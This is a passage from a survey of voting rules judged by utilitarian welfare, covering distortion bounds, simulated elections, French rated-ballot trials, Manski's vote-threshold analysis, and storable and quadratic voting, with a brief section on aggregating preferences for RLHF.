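Plurality loses its advantage because similar candidates still split the vote, so a candidate with a small but united following can win. Plurality Veto, which is optimal among deterministic rules in the distance model, now has a distortion that grows with the logarithm of m. However, the gap between Borda and plurality is large only when there are many candidates. At β = 5, the proven lower limit for plurality exceeds Borda's upper limit only when there are at least 13 candidates. These theorems don't show that Borda has the better guarantee in an election with five candidates.

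The good results also depend on voters reliably making more mistakes when they are closer to indifferent. If the 51 voters lean only slightly towards A but all recognise A's party label, they will vote for A every time, and the ratio returns to nearly 3. The model also makes an interpersonal comparison by giving every voter the same β, because this implies that voters who make mistakes equally often have equal differences in utility.

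Alipour and Goyal point out an awkward mismatch between their voters, who respond to differences in utility, and distortion, which is a ratio. If every voter gets a utility of 0.1 from one candidate and 0.01 from the other, the first is ten times as good, yet at β = 5 about 39% of voters will rank the second higher. They also note a long-standing objection to the distance model. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued over sixty years ago that spatial models don't fit real electorates.

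### Learning from human preferences

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on people's comparisons between possible responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback). There are so many possible responses that a bound depending on m is useless. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, therefore describe each response by d features and each person by the weight they put on each feature. A person's utility for a response is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights, and both sets of numbers are non-negative and total 1. The best lottery then has a distortion of order √d, and the best deterministic rule has a distortion between order d² and order d³, however many responses there are. Adding copies of a response doesn't weaken these bounds, but enough copies of a bad response can dominate the harmonic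 rule's lottery. Ge and colleagues also tested rules on film ratings and on opinions about abortion, and found that the worst-case ratio fell as they used more features, although the theoretical lower bounds rise. They first fitted the film ratings to the linear model, so this doesn't show that people's utilities are linear.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied the same application in 2025 with noisy comparisons like those above. According to Alipour and Goyal, the three found that Borda's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, while the distortion of maximal lotteries, a randomised rule based on one-to-one contests, grows only linearly. Borda is close to methods that developers already use. All of these results assume that alignment should maximise the sum of utilities, and people who disagree about abortion may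 well disagree about that aim too.

### Guarantees for people who reject the sum

Boutilier and colleagues think the utilitarian aim is appropriate under three conditions: people have cardinal utilities, comparing utilities between people makes sense, and the goal is to maximize their sum. They say none of these conditions holds in every setting, but all three hold at least approximately in areas such as online commerce. Their main application is software that recommends something to a group, though they also mention public policy. Maximizing the sum is much easier to accept as a goal when friends choose a film than when a country chooses a government.

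A guarantee about the sum of utilities is of little use to someone who rejects the sum as a measure of welfare. If 60 voters care only about A and 40 care only about B, majority rule achieves a perfect ratio of 1 even though 40 people get nothing. Other measures of welfare have worst-case theorems too. Armstrong and Mattei cite a rule by Ebadian and colleagues that always comes within a factor of order log m of the best Nash welfare, which is based on the product of voters' utilities. That factor grows more slowly than the √m for the sum. Nash welfare also doesn't require each voter's utilities to total 1, because doubling one voter's utilities scales every candidate's Nash welfare equally and leaves the ratio unchanged.

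Guarantees carry over more easily in the distance model. Cai and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem that a rule with distortion D for average distance has distortion at most D + 2 for a broad class of other measures, including the worst-off voter's distance from the winner. A rule that guarantees 3 for the average therefore guarantees 5 for the worst-off. This is weaker support for the proxy version of the utilitarian claim than it looks, because the result follows largely from the distance assumption. Let o be the candidate that minimizes the worst-off voter's distance, and M that distance. If even one voter prefers c to o, then c and o are at most 2M apart, so no voter is more than 3M from c. Even a candidate with a single supporter can meet the guarantee for the worst-off, so it is little help in choosing between rules.

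Which rule has the best guarantee depends on whether we measure the voters' total cost or the median voter's cost. Copeland guarantees a factor of 5 on both measures, and *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 5 for the median. A utilitarian who wants the best worst-case guarantee should prefer Plurality Veto to Copeland, but someone who cares about the median voter has no such reason to prefer it.

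## Simulated elections

Theorems about average welfare mostly assume that voters are independent and candidates interchangeable, while worst-case guarantees do not account for how likely the worst case is. A simulation can avoid both problems. The researcher writes a program that generates an electorate in which every voter's utilities are known, then runs the same election under each voting rule. However, the results depend on how the program generates the electorate.

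### One election inside the computer

Suppose the program spreads voters evenly along a political line from 0 to 100 and places three candidates on it: A at 50, B at 65 and C at 100. A voter's utility for a candidate falls by 1 for each unit of distance between them. The average voter is 25 from A, 27.25 from B and 50 from C, so A has the largest utilitarian sum.

Next, the program sets what the voters know. It can give them no information or show them a poll. Here a poll of first choices would put A on 57.5%, B on 25% and C on 17.5%.

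The program then turns utilities into ballots. An honest voter ranks nearer candidates higher. If the ballot asks for scores from 0 to 1, the voter gives 1 to the best candidate, 0 to the worst and a proportional score to the one in between. For example, a voter at 20 is 30 from A, 45 from B and 80 from C, and so gives A 1, B 0.7 and C 0.

A has a majority of first choices, so plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method elect A. The Borda count also elects A. Score voting elects B, whose average score is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for A. C is so far to the right that, by comparison, voters on the left give B a high score. Under STAR voting, A and B go to a runoff, which A wins.

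Finally, the program compares the winner with the best candidate. A candidate drawn at random is 34.1 from the average voter. Electing A reduces this distance by 9.1 and electing B reduces it by 6.8, so score voting achieves 75% of the possible gain in this election and the other rules achieve all of it.

If the voters have seen the poll, they may exaggerate on their score ballots. Those who prefer A to B score A at 1 and B at 0, and those who prefer B do the opposite. A then wins by 57.5 to 42.5, so in this case strategic voting raises total utility. A full study repeats these steps thousands of times with new voters and candidates and averages the results.

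### Where the utilities come from

The simplest voter model draws every utility independently at random. Its main attraction, according to the Center for Election Science's documentation, is that it has no settings for a researcher to tune. But all the candidates have the same underlying quality, so large elections end in near ties, and Condorcet cycles are far too common. The model therefore can't test how well a rule finds a clearly superior candidate.

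Spatial models place voters and candidates in a space of one or more issues, as in the example above, usually with a bell curve for both. Candidates near the centre are then stronger than those at the edges, and the center squeeze can occur. A symmetric bell curve almost never produces a cycle, so the model is a poor test of how well rules resolve cycles. It also overstates how well Condorcet methods perform. If the curve is equally wide in every direction and the electorate is large, the candidate nearest the centre wins every one-to-one contest and also has the smallest total distance from the voters. The majority's choice is then also the utilitarian choice, so a Condorcet method scores close to 100%.

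Clustered models are meant as a compromise between these. In the Center's version, issues fall into groups, such as social or foreign policy, and voters form clusters within each group. The program adds voters one at a time, and each new voter either joins an existing cluster, with a probability that grows with the cluster's size, or starts a new one. Each cluster has its own typical position, spread of opinion and level of caring about the issues, so one bloc can have more at stake than another, which is impossible with independent utilities. Cycles occur in roughly 5% to 15% of elections, depending on the settings. Clustered models also require more arbitrary settings than the others.

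The Center sorts its simulated elections into types to make those settings matter less. In almost half of the elections, the Condorcet winner also wins under plurality, and any reasonable rule should do well. About 9% are center squeezes, which cause trouble for instant-runoff voting, and another 9% have a spoiler, which mainly causes trouble for plurality. Only about 2% have a cycle. A different voter model would mostly change how common each type is, with less effect on how well a rule does within a type.

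Other simulations take the utilities from surveys. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used the German Politbarometer, in which people rate politicians on a numerical scale. They took 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 and made an election out of every trio of politicians in each survey, 126,637 elections in all. They made 847 more from American National Election Studies ratings in presidential years from 1972 to 2008. The respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since their ratings didn't decide an election. But the method treats a rating as a utility, and Green-Armytage and his co-authors acknowledge that they don't know how comparable ratings are between people.

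How researchers model voters' preferences depends partly on their field. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) reports that impartial cultures are standard in social choice theory and spatial models are standard in political science.

### What happens when voters are honest

The early studies were small. In 1983, Robert Bordley drew utilities from uniform and bell-shaped distributions and allowed voters' preferences to be correlated. In 1984, Samuel Merrill used independent utilities for one set of results and a spatial model for another. Green-Armytage and colleagues summarise the studies' common findings that Borda and approval voting do relatively well and plurality does badly, which also match Weber's analytic results.

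Warren Smith's *Range voting* (2000) was a much larger study. It compared about 30 combinations of rule and voter behaviour in 144 settings, with 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates and six ways of generating utilities. Score voting, which Smith calls "range voting", had the lowest Bayesian regret in every setting, whether voters were honest or strategic. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* converted two of Smith's five-candidate results into percentages on the VSE scale. Model 1 has 20 voters with independent utilities, and model 2 has 50 voters whose utilities depend partly on two issues. Both Smith and Shentrup advocate score voting.

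| Rule | Honest, model 1 | Honest, model 2 | Strategic, model 1 | Strategic, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.7% | 94.7% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Borda | 91.3% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Condorcet (least reversal) | 85.2% | 85.4% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Instant-runoff | 78.5% | 76.3% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 62.3% | 39.1% | 39.2% |

The 91.3% figure for honest Borda voters in model 1 matches Weber's formula for five candidates, which is a good sign that the program works. Smith was suspicious of Merrill's program because it gave every rule a perfect score in two-candidate elections, even though majorities can be wrong. A bug could explain the perfect scores, but rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would also produce them.

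Smith also simulated voters who misjudge their own interests, by adding random noise to each voter's utilities before the vote and measuring regret with the true utilities. At the highest noise level, with 200 voters and five candidates with independent utilities, his regrets convert to 26% for honest score voting, 25% for Borda, 24% for approval and Condorcet, 22% for instant-runoff and 19% for plurality. This supports the old forum argument that plurality would still be worse than approval voting if voters were poor judges of what is good for them. It also suggests that better-informed voters could matter far more than a better rule. However, the noise was independent for each voter, so the test doesn't cover a campaign that misleads a whole bloc in the same direction.

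The survey-based elections make the differences between rules look smaller. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules, and counted how often honest voting elected the candidate with the largest sum of ratings. They also counted how often no group of voters could have obtained a winner they all preferred by changing their ballots. These are some of the results from the German data:

| Rule | Elects the best candidate | No group can gain by strategy |
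|---|---|---|
| Score, using the ratings as they are | 100% | 18% |
| Score, with each ballot rescaled | 95.5% | 70% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 62% |
| Approval | 95.4% | 72% |
| Minimax (a Condorcet method) | 95.2% | 85% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant-runoff | 95.2% | 98% |
| Instant-runoff | 94.5% | 98% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77% |
| First choice on a random ballot | 51.8% | 100% |

Picking one of three candidates at random would elect the best one a third of the time, so all the serious rules do well. The gap between Borda and minimax is about one election in 400. Choosing between them on utilitarian grounds would be hard to justify, given that minimax is so much harder to manipulate. Green-Armytage and colleagues favour the hybrid of Condorcet and instant-runoff, which elects the best candidate about a third of a percentage point less often than rescaled score voting but is open to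 manipulation in only 2% of the elections instead of 30%.

The most elaborate of these simulations is in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023). Its main comparison uses a clustered voter model and 10,000 electorates, each with 5,001 voters and six candidates. STAR voting and Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE of the methods tested. Smith/Minimax is a Condorcet method. If there is no Condorcet winner, it takes the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside the group, and elects the one whose worst defeat is narrowest. Approval voting, with or without a runoff between the top two, also did well when voters behaved in the most favourable way.

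In an appendix, Wolk and colleagues report runs of 4,000 elections each with independent utilities, with two- and three-dimensional spatial models, and with three, nine and twelve candidates. They also tried perfectly accurate polls, and first polls in which almost everyone approves only one candidate. They describe the results as broadly similar. Sara Wolk is executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR voting, and she and her colleagues declare this as a conflict of interest. They also say that Quinn's early simulations came before serious STAR activism, and that he had hoped they would favour a different family of rules, based on median ratings. A Condorcet method came top, which is also some reassurance, since an author trying to promote STAR would be unlikely to arrange that result.

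### What happens when voters use polls

In Smith's table, every rule except score and approval voting performs far worse when voters are strategic. His strategic voters know which two candidates are the frontrunners. On a ranked ballot, they put the frontrunner they prefer first and the other last. On a score ballot, they give the maximum score to candidates they like better than the average of the two frontrunners and the minimum to the rest, which turns score voting into approval voting. Smith proved that with such voters in a large electorate, barring ties, plurality, instant-runoff voting and several Condorcet methods elect whichever frontrunner the majority prefers. He called this "very damning testimony" against the supposed improvements on plurality.

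The result depends on the program always making candidates 1 and 2 the frontrunners, whatever the voters think of them. Under plurality, this amounts to a majority vote between two candidates picked at random. When five candidates have independent utilities, the better of a random two provides on average 49% of the gain that the best of all five would. Majority rule captures about 82% of that 49%, or 40% of the possible gain, which is close to the simulation's 39%. So the strategic figures for plurality and instant-runoff voting mostly measure the loss from arbitrary frontrunners. Score voting avoids some of this loss because its voters can still support a third candidate alongside the frontrunner they prefer. That is an advantage when polls are worthless, but real polls usually give some indication of which candidates people like. Shentrup's claim that score voting would double the benefit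 of inventing democracy relies on plurality's score being around 50%, and so largely on the assumption that polls are worthless.

In later models, the polls depend on the voters. Wolk and colleagues simulate an approval poll with some random error, and their voters use it to estimate each candidate's chances. Strategic voting of this kind raised VSE under every rule where it was in the voters' interest. Under plurality, for example, people can vote for a popular compromise instead of a favourite who has no chance of winning.

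Wolk and colleagues also measured how much voters gain from strategy. For each strategy, they converted the voters in a faction one at a time until the winner changed, then recorded the decisive voter's gain as a percentage of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. Betraying one's favourite gained 14% under plurality and 3% under instant-runoff voting. The best targeted strategy gained 10% under approval voting, where it meant approving the preferred frontrunner and everyone better, and 2% under STAR. Under Smith/Minimax, every targeted strategy they tried backfired on average. This undercuts Smith's low score for strategic Condorcet voting, because that score depends on voters exaggerating in a way that may well hurt them. Under approval voting, a strategy of betraying one's favourite gained 9.8%, even though approving the favourite as well can never do harm. Wolk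 and colleagues reported this awkward result only in the appendix and left it off the charts because they feared readers would misunderstand it.

Aki Lehtinen makes a more general case for strategic voting. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), he simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Each voter received a noisy signal of the candidates' support, worked out which ties were likely, and voted to maximise expected utility. Lehtinen measured how often the candidate with the largest sum of utilities won.

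The 100-voter election from the start of the report shows why strategic voting can help. C's supporters have utilities of 10 for C, 7 for B and 0 for A. If we ignore ties between B and C, they do better under plurality by voting for B when a tie between A and B is more than 1.4 times as likely as a tie between A and C. In the second version of the election, their utility for B is only 1, so a tie between A and B must be more than 10 times as likely. A plurality ballot doesn't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, but the decision to vote strategically depends on it. Broadly acceptable candidates therefore gain many strategic votes and lose few, which Lehtinen calls counterbalancing.

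The effect can be large. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) summarises his plurality results as a rise from about 35% to as much as 95%. The biggest improvements came when one candidate was a well-liked second choice and another was a poorly liked second choice. Plurality with honest voting ignores second choices, so it did little better than chance in those elections.

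Plurality voting is good at electing the candidate with the highest total utility only when voters are well informed. When voters knew only about others' first choices, many abandoned the best candidate because they thought that candidate couldn't win. Plurality became very efficient once voters also had some idea of how strongly others felt and refused to switch to a second choice they barely preferred to their last. Approval voting did well under a wider range of assumptions about voters' information.

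Strategic voting also helped the Borda count, which has a reputation for being easy to manipulate. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) simulated voters who could bury a strong rival of their favourite or promote a compromise over a hopeless favourite. The candidate with the largest total utility won more often than under honest voting, except when people voted strategically for the slightest expected gain and the strength of their preferences was nearly unrelated to their rankings. Strategic voting helped even when some kinds of voter stayed honest.

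In the same simulations, however, strategic voting made the Condorcet winner less likely to win. So whether strategy improves the Borda count depends on whether the aim is the largest total utility or the majority's choice, and the proxy version of the utilitarian claim fails here. Lehtinen replies that if strength of preference affects how people vote, ignoring it when judging the result is biased. This reply isn't convincing as it stands, because a majoritarian can agree that strong feelings explain people's votes and still deny that those feelings should count for more.

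Ianovski and colleagues were more pessimistic about strategic voting, finding that a single manipulator nearly always reduced welfare. Most of their elections had ten voters, one of whom knew exactly how the other nine would vote. They tested 15 scoring rules, with 10,000 elections for each setting, and measured welfare in three ways: the winner's average place on the ballots, the winner's place on the unhappiest voter's ballot, and a Nash measure based on the product of Borda points. Plurality was one of the few rules under which manipulation improved welfare, but it was usually still the worst rule.

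The results differ from Lehtinen's mainly because of who votes strategically. When everyone responds to polls, opposing exaggerations can offset one another, but nothing offsets those of a single well-informed manipulator. Ianovski and colleagues describe an earlier model of open primaries with the same pattern, in which welfare was lowest when only one party's supporters voted strategically and highest when everyone did. Lehtinen's model suits a national election with decent polling, while Ianovski and colleagues' model suits a small committee with one strategic member.

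The most useful result of the simulations concerns people who reject total utility as the measure of a good outcome. Manipulation did the most damage to the rules designed to maximise Nash welfare or the position of the worst-off, because they penalise a last place so heavily that a single voter can almost veto a candidate. Outside the model with random rankings, these rules were rarely the best choice even by their own standard. When voters and candidates were spread over one or two dimensions and there were more than 12 candidates, approving half the field was the best rule on all three measures. Theorists with different aims would therefore choose the same rule, which is good evidence for the proxy version in that setting. With random rankings and a modest number of candidates, each measure still favoured a different rule.

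### Is score voting marking its own exam?

A sceptic may find Smith's results unsurprising. The measure used to compare voting rules adds up voters' utilities, and honest score voting adds up scores that voters derive from their utilities. If score voting wins because it resembles the measure, its win is little evidence that it is a better rule.

The objection is correct for unscaled ballots. Score voting gets 100% in the German data because the ballots are the utilities. When each voter rescales their scores to use the whole range, the figure drops to 95.5%, and score voting loses almost all of its lead over Borda.

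Smith's honest voters stretch their ballots, so his results are not true by definition. With independent utilities and 20 voters, his regrets for score voting convert to 81% with two candidates, where it is the same as majority rule, 91% with three, 95% with four and 97% with five. But the voter model still makes the results partly circular. When utilities are independent, no bloc has more at stake than another, and as the number of candidates grows, the gap between a voter's best and worst candidates becomes more similar across voters. Stretched ballots then nearly match the utilities. Stretching does serious damage in the example with candidates at 50, 65 and 100 because it distorts the ballots of everyone on the left in the same way.

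Limiting the number of possible scores does little to answer the objection. Wolk and colleagues report that in earlier simulations a scale of 0 to 5 clearly outperformed coarser ones, while finer scales brought diminishing returns. A six-point ballot evidently preserves most of the resemblance. Strategy removes more of it, since Smith's strategic voters use only the ends of the scale, and the result falls by about 18 points. Score voting still came first, but largely because arbitrary frontrunners lowered its rivals' results even more. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* also reports lower regret for score voting than for instant-runoff or Condorcet methods when only some voters are strategic.

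The success of Condorcet methods is better evidence against the objection, because it shows that a rule can do well on a utilitarian test without collecting utilities. These methods ignore how strongly voters feel, yet one of them tied with STAR for first in the 2023 study. Smith himself later announced that Condorcet methods are asymptotically optimal, and better than score voting, in what he called a continuum model with honest voters. He warned that such results are sensitive to the model.

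The test still isn't neutral, because symmetric spatial models favour Condorcet methods for other reasons. Ianovski and colleagues also use assumptions that determine the winner. They measure welfare by average place on the ballot, so the Borda count comes first by definition when voters are honest. Interpreting a simulation therefore requires checking which rule would win automatically under its assumptions and how well the result holds when they change. By that standard, the case for score voting over Borda or a Condorcet method is weak, but the case against plurality doesn't depend on choosing a ballot that resembles the welfare measure.

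### Which rankings survive

Green-Armytage and colleagues provide the best check, because they ran the same 54 rules on six sources of elections. The rules' efficiency scores had a correlation of at least 0.86 between any two of four sources: both surveys, an eight-dimensional spatial model, and a model in which every division of voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Scores from a one-dimensional spatial model differed most, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.79. In that model only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice, which they say is nothing like real rankings of politicians.

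A few results are consistent across sources when voters are honest. Plurality does worse than instant-runoff voting, which does worse than Borda and the Condorcet methods, in the German surveys and in both columns of Smith's table. Among scoring rules, giving second place some intermediate number of points beats both plurality and veto in all six sources. The main exception is when voters already agree. When Ianovski and colleagues drew ballots from the rankings of figure-skating judges, where one skater was clearly the best, plurality was among the best rules because its ballots gave a manipulator so few options.

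The order of the better rules is much less stable. Approval voting is ahead of the Condorcet method in Smith's first model and behind it in his second. At least one scoring rule matches or beats the best ranked rules in five of the six sources used by Green-Armytage and colleagues, but in the one-dimensional model every scoring rule loses to the Condorcet methods. Instant-runoff voting is clearly better than plurality when voters are honest, but no better when they follow Smith's strategy. Plurality's disadvantage also varies widely, from about five percentage points behind Borda in the German surveys to 24 or more in Smith's elections with honest voters. These figures measure different things, with three candidates in one case and five in the other, and neither is a reliable estimate of what a country would gain by changing its rule.

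### What the program holds fixed

Simulations usually give every rule the same candidates, but in real elections the rule affects who stands. VSE measures the winner against the best candidate in the race, however poor the field is. With independent uniform utilities and a large electorate, plurality scores 82% with two candidates and 65% with five. Yet the five-candidate race elects a better winner on average, 0.75 standard deviations above the average candidate rather than 0.46, because there are more good candidates to choose from. A rule that attracts more candidates could therefore have a lower VSE and still elect better winners.

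Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that if voters always strategically abandon third parties under plurality, a better third-party candidate can't win, and established-party politicians face less competition and have less reason to perform well. They add that instant-runoff voting gives candidates more incentive to drop out than the Condorcet hybrid does. When a Condorcet winner exists, removing a losing candidate can't change the result under a Condorcet method, so no losing candidate has to withdraw to help an ally.

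Candidates also choose what to promise and whom to attack. A rule that rewards second choices may encourage them to court their rivals' supporters, which would change the voters' utilities. The programs described here draw positions and utilities before the campaign starts, so they can't detect this effect. If a rule moved every candidate closer to what voters want, its VSE might not change, because the best candidate and the random candidate would both improve.

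The simulations also leave out the complexity of voting and counting. Simulated voters never misread a ballot or give up halfway through ranking a dozen names, and simulated counts are never late or disputed. Wolk and colleagues mention evidence that instant-runoff voting may increase the number of spoiled ballots, and that local officials can't simply add up its results as they can with STAR. They chose a six-point scale partly because finer scales demand more of voters without making their answers much more reliable. When the simulated VSE of two rules differs by less than a percentage point, these practical differences could easily matter more.

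## Evidence from real voters and experimental elections

Researchers who study real elections have only the ballots, and most ballots contain little about how much voters care, whereas in a simulation every voter's utilities are known. Researchers have tried three approaches to this problem: working out what an ordinary vote count implies about total welfare, asking voters to rate the candidates, and making voters give something up to express a strong preference.

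### What a majority vote reveals

Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a vote between the status quo, A, and a proposal, B. Everyone has to vote and chooses the option that is better for them. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and are comparable between people. The average utility under A is known because people already live with it, but nobody has tried B.

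Suppose A gives everyone a utility of 0.7, and 60% vote for B. Each supporter must get more than 0.7 from B, but at most 1. Each opponent must get less than 0.7, and possibly 0. B's average utility therefore lies between

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

The status quo's 0.7 falls inside this range, so the vote doesn't show which option has the larger sum of utilities. Manski proves that this holds whenever both options receive votes, however lopsided the result.

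Keeping A could forgo up to 0.18 in average utility (0.88 − 0.7), while adopting B could lose up to 0.28 (0.7 − 0.42). A decision-maker who wants to limit the largest possible mistake should therefore keep A, despite the 60% majority for B. Manski shows that this approach, known as minimax regret, adopts the proposal exactly when its share of the vote is larger than the average utility of the status quo. If A's average utility were only 0.4, B should win even with 45% of the vote. A better status quo leaves people more to lose and less to gain from a change, so the change needs more support. Someone who puts B's expected utility at the midpoint of its possible range follows the same rule, while someone who considers only the worst case never adopts anything new.

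Manski thinks societies that want to maximise total welfare should seriously consider a threshold that rises with the welfare of the status quo. He knows of no voting procedure that has one. But such a threshold depends on where the welfare scale ends. If we decide that the best possible life is twice as good as we had assumed, the status quo's score falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the 60% that was too little before is now enough.

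Stronger assumptions can make the range much narrower. Suppose A's average is still 0.7, but B's supporters have 0.9 under A and its opponents have 0.4. The supporters can then gain at most 0.1 each and the opponents can lose at most 0.4, so B's average lies between 0.54 and 0.76. That range still includes 0.7, so either option could have the higher average. To tell which does, we need an assumption about the size of the gains and losses. If nobody's gain or loss is more than twice anyone else's, any majority above two-thirds is enough to show that its preferred option has the higher average. If the average voter and the median voter favour the same option, as in Pivato's theorem, any majority is enough. Pivato called his condition "a mild assumption", which Manski considers optimistic, and a vote count can't show whether it holds.

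### Rated ballots in French polling stations

Rated ballots collect the missing information directly. According to *Framed Field Experiments* (2010), large trials in France began at the 2002 presidential election, when researchers tested approval voting with 5,000 voters. After casting their official vote, people could fill in an experimental ballot on the same candidates.

Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, report on the trial they ran during the first round in 2012. They worked in five polling stations in three places, where 2,340 of the 4,319 people who voted agreed to take part. Everyone tried approval voting and one form of score voting. The scale was 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. François Hollande, who went on to win the presidency, came first on every scale, but the order below him changed a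 lot:

| Candidate | Official first round | Approval | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen had devoted supporters but little appeal to other voters. Only 12% of the people who hadn't voted for her approved of her, while the equivalent figure for the centrist François Bayrou was 33%. The official rule lets voters name only one candidate, so those who choose someone else can't show that they also find Bayrou acceptable. This favours candidates like Le Pen, whereas rated ballots favour candidates like Bayrou.

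Hollande's supporters were overrepresented among the volunteers. Of those who disclosed their official vote, 41% had chosen him, compared with 29% of voters nationally. Baujard and her co-authors corrected for this by weighting the 1,294 ballots with a disclosed vote so that each candidate's supporters had their national share. This weighting doesn't correct for differences between, for example, Sarkozy voters who volunteer for experiments and those who don't. Hollande's lead was also tiny on two of the scales. He averaged 0.94 to Bayrou's 0.92 on the scale from 0 to 2, and 0.14 to 0.11 on the scale from −1 to 1. With only a few hundred ballots per scale, we can't be certain that score voting would have elected him.

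*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes another trial, which the researchers ran in 2017. After the 661 ballots from Hérouville, a town in Normandy, were weighted to match the national vote, Emmanuel Macron won under approval voting and on scales of 0 to 3 and 0 to 5. He also won the official election. Benoît Hamon, who officially came fifth with 6% of the vote, rose to third on all three ballots.

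### Why a rating is not yet a utility

If ratings were utilities, ballots marked −1, 0 and 1 should give the same result as ballots marked 0, 1 and 2, since adding 1 to every utility doesn't change which candidate has the largest sum. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that the two scales gave different results in the 2012 data. But the scales were used in different towns, and a blank counted as 0 on both, which is the middle grade on the first scale and the lowest on the second.

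The 2017 trial removed both problems. In Strasbourg, voters received one of the ballots at random, and a blank always counted as the lowest grade. These are some of the unweighted averages for the two three-point scales, with 1 added to the grades on the negative scale:

| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
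| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Jacques Cheminade's score more than doubled. Few voters knew much about him, and many people will give an obscure candidate a 0 when it is the lowest grade, but not a −1. Le Pen gained almost nothing, because people who disliked her gave her the lowest grade whatever its label. The winner also changed, from Mélenchon to Hamon. With about 250 ballots per scale, the change of winner could be due to chance, but Hamon's own rise is too large for that. The same problem affects simulations that treat survey ratings as utilities, such as those by Green-Armytage and colleagues, because the ratings they add up may partly reflect the questionnaire's labels.

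The length of the scale mattered less. In Hérouville, 48% approved of Macron, 48% put him in the upper half of the 0 to 3 scale, and 51% did so on the 0 to 5 scale. Ratings seem to be a fairly stable guide to which candidates a voter finds acceptable, but a less stable guide to how strongly the voter feels.

Longer scales also made voters' influence less equal. In Hérouville, 84% of voters used the full range of the 0 to 3 scale, but only 65% used the full range of the 0 to 5 scale. Nearly everyone gave somebody a 0, so the difference came from people who didn't give anyone the top grade. Someone whose favourite gets 3 out of 5 has at most three-fifths of the possible influence on the gap between two candidates. This is appropriate if the voter has less at stake. But Baujard and her co-authors think many such voters felt no candidate deserved a 5. Those voters may care about the result as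 much as anyone, and their ballots look the same as those of voters with less at stake. Rescaling everyone's grades to the full range would restore equal influence, but it would also erase any real difference in stakes.

Most voters in the 2017 trial did not exaggerate their scores. Only 4.5% of the ballots on the scale from 0 to 5 used nothing but 0s and 5s. In *Not-so-strategic voters*, Baujard and Lebon (2022) classify less than 7% of the trial's votes as insincere and strategic. When voters had to choose between expressing their views and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to choose expression. Smith's simulated strategists, by contrast, turn every score ballot into an approval ballot. However, the trial ballots did not count towards the election result. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon expect more strategy if a country adopted the rule, since parties and the media would explain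 how to use it.

### Making strong preferences costly

Voters give up nothing by rating a candidate 5 instead of 3, so little stops them from exaggerating. Storable votes and quadratic voting are meant to solve this problem by making voters give something up for extra influence.

Storable votes work when several issues are on the ballot. In one version, voters get a regular vote on each issue and a single bonus vote to use on any issue they like. Suppose 60 people mildly favour closing a school and 40 strongly oppose it. If the 40 use their bonus votes on the school and the 60 use theirs on something else, the school stays open by 80 votes to 60. Because each voter has only one bonus vote, people have a reason to save it for the issue that matters most to them. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, tested the idea in a laboratory. The subjects didn't follow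 the theoretically best strategies, which are hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and this was enough to bring welfare very close to the theoretical prediction.

Quadratic voting lets people buy any number of votes on an issue, but n votes cost n² credits. The first vote therefore costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth, which is the voter's stake in the issue multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. If a vote is worth 6 credits to one voter, she buys a third vote for 5 credits but not a fourth for 7. Her neighbour has twice as much at stake, so a vote is worth 12 credits to him and he buys twice as many, stopping after the sixth, which costs 11.

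In general, if a voter's stake is u and each vote has a chance q of changing the result, the voter chooses v to maximise

uqv − v²

which gives v = uq/2. As long as q is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to stakes, and the side with the larger total stake wins. Other prices don't achieve this. If every vote cost the same, anyone who thought one vote worth buying would keep buying until their money ran out or their votes noticeably changed the odds. If n votes cost n³, someone with four times the stake would buy only twice as many votes.

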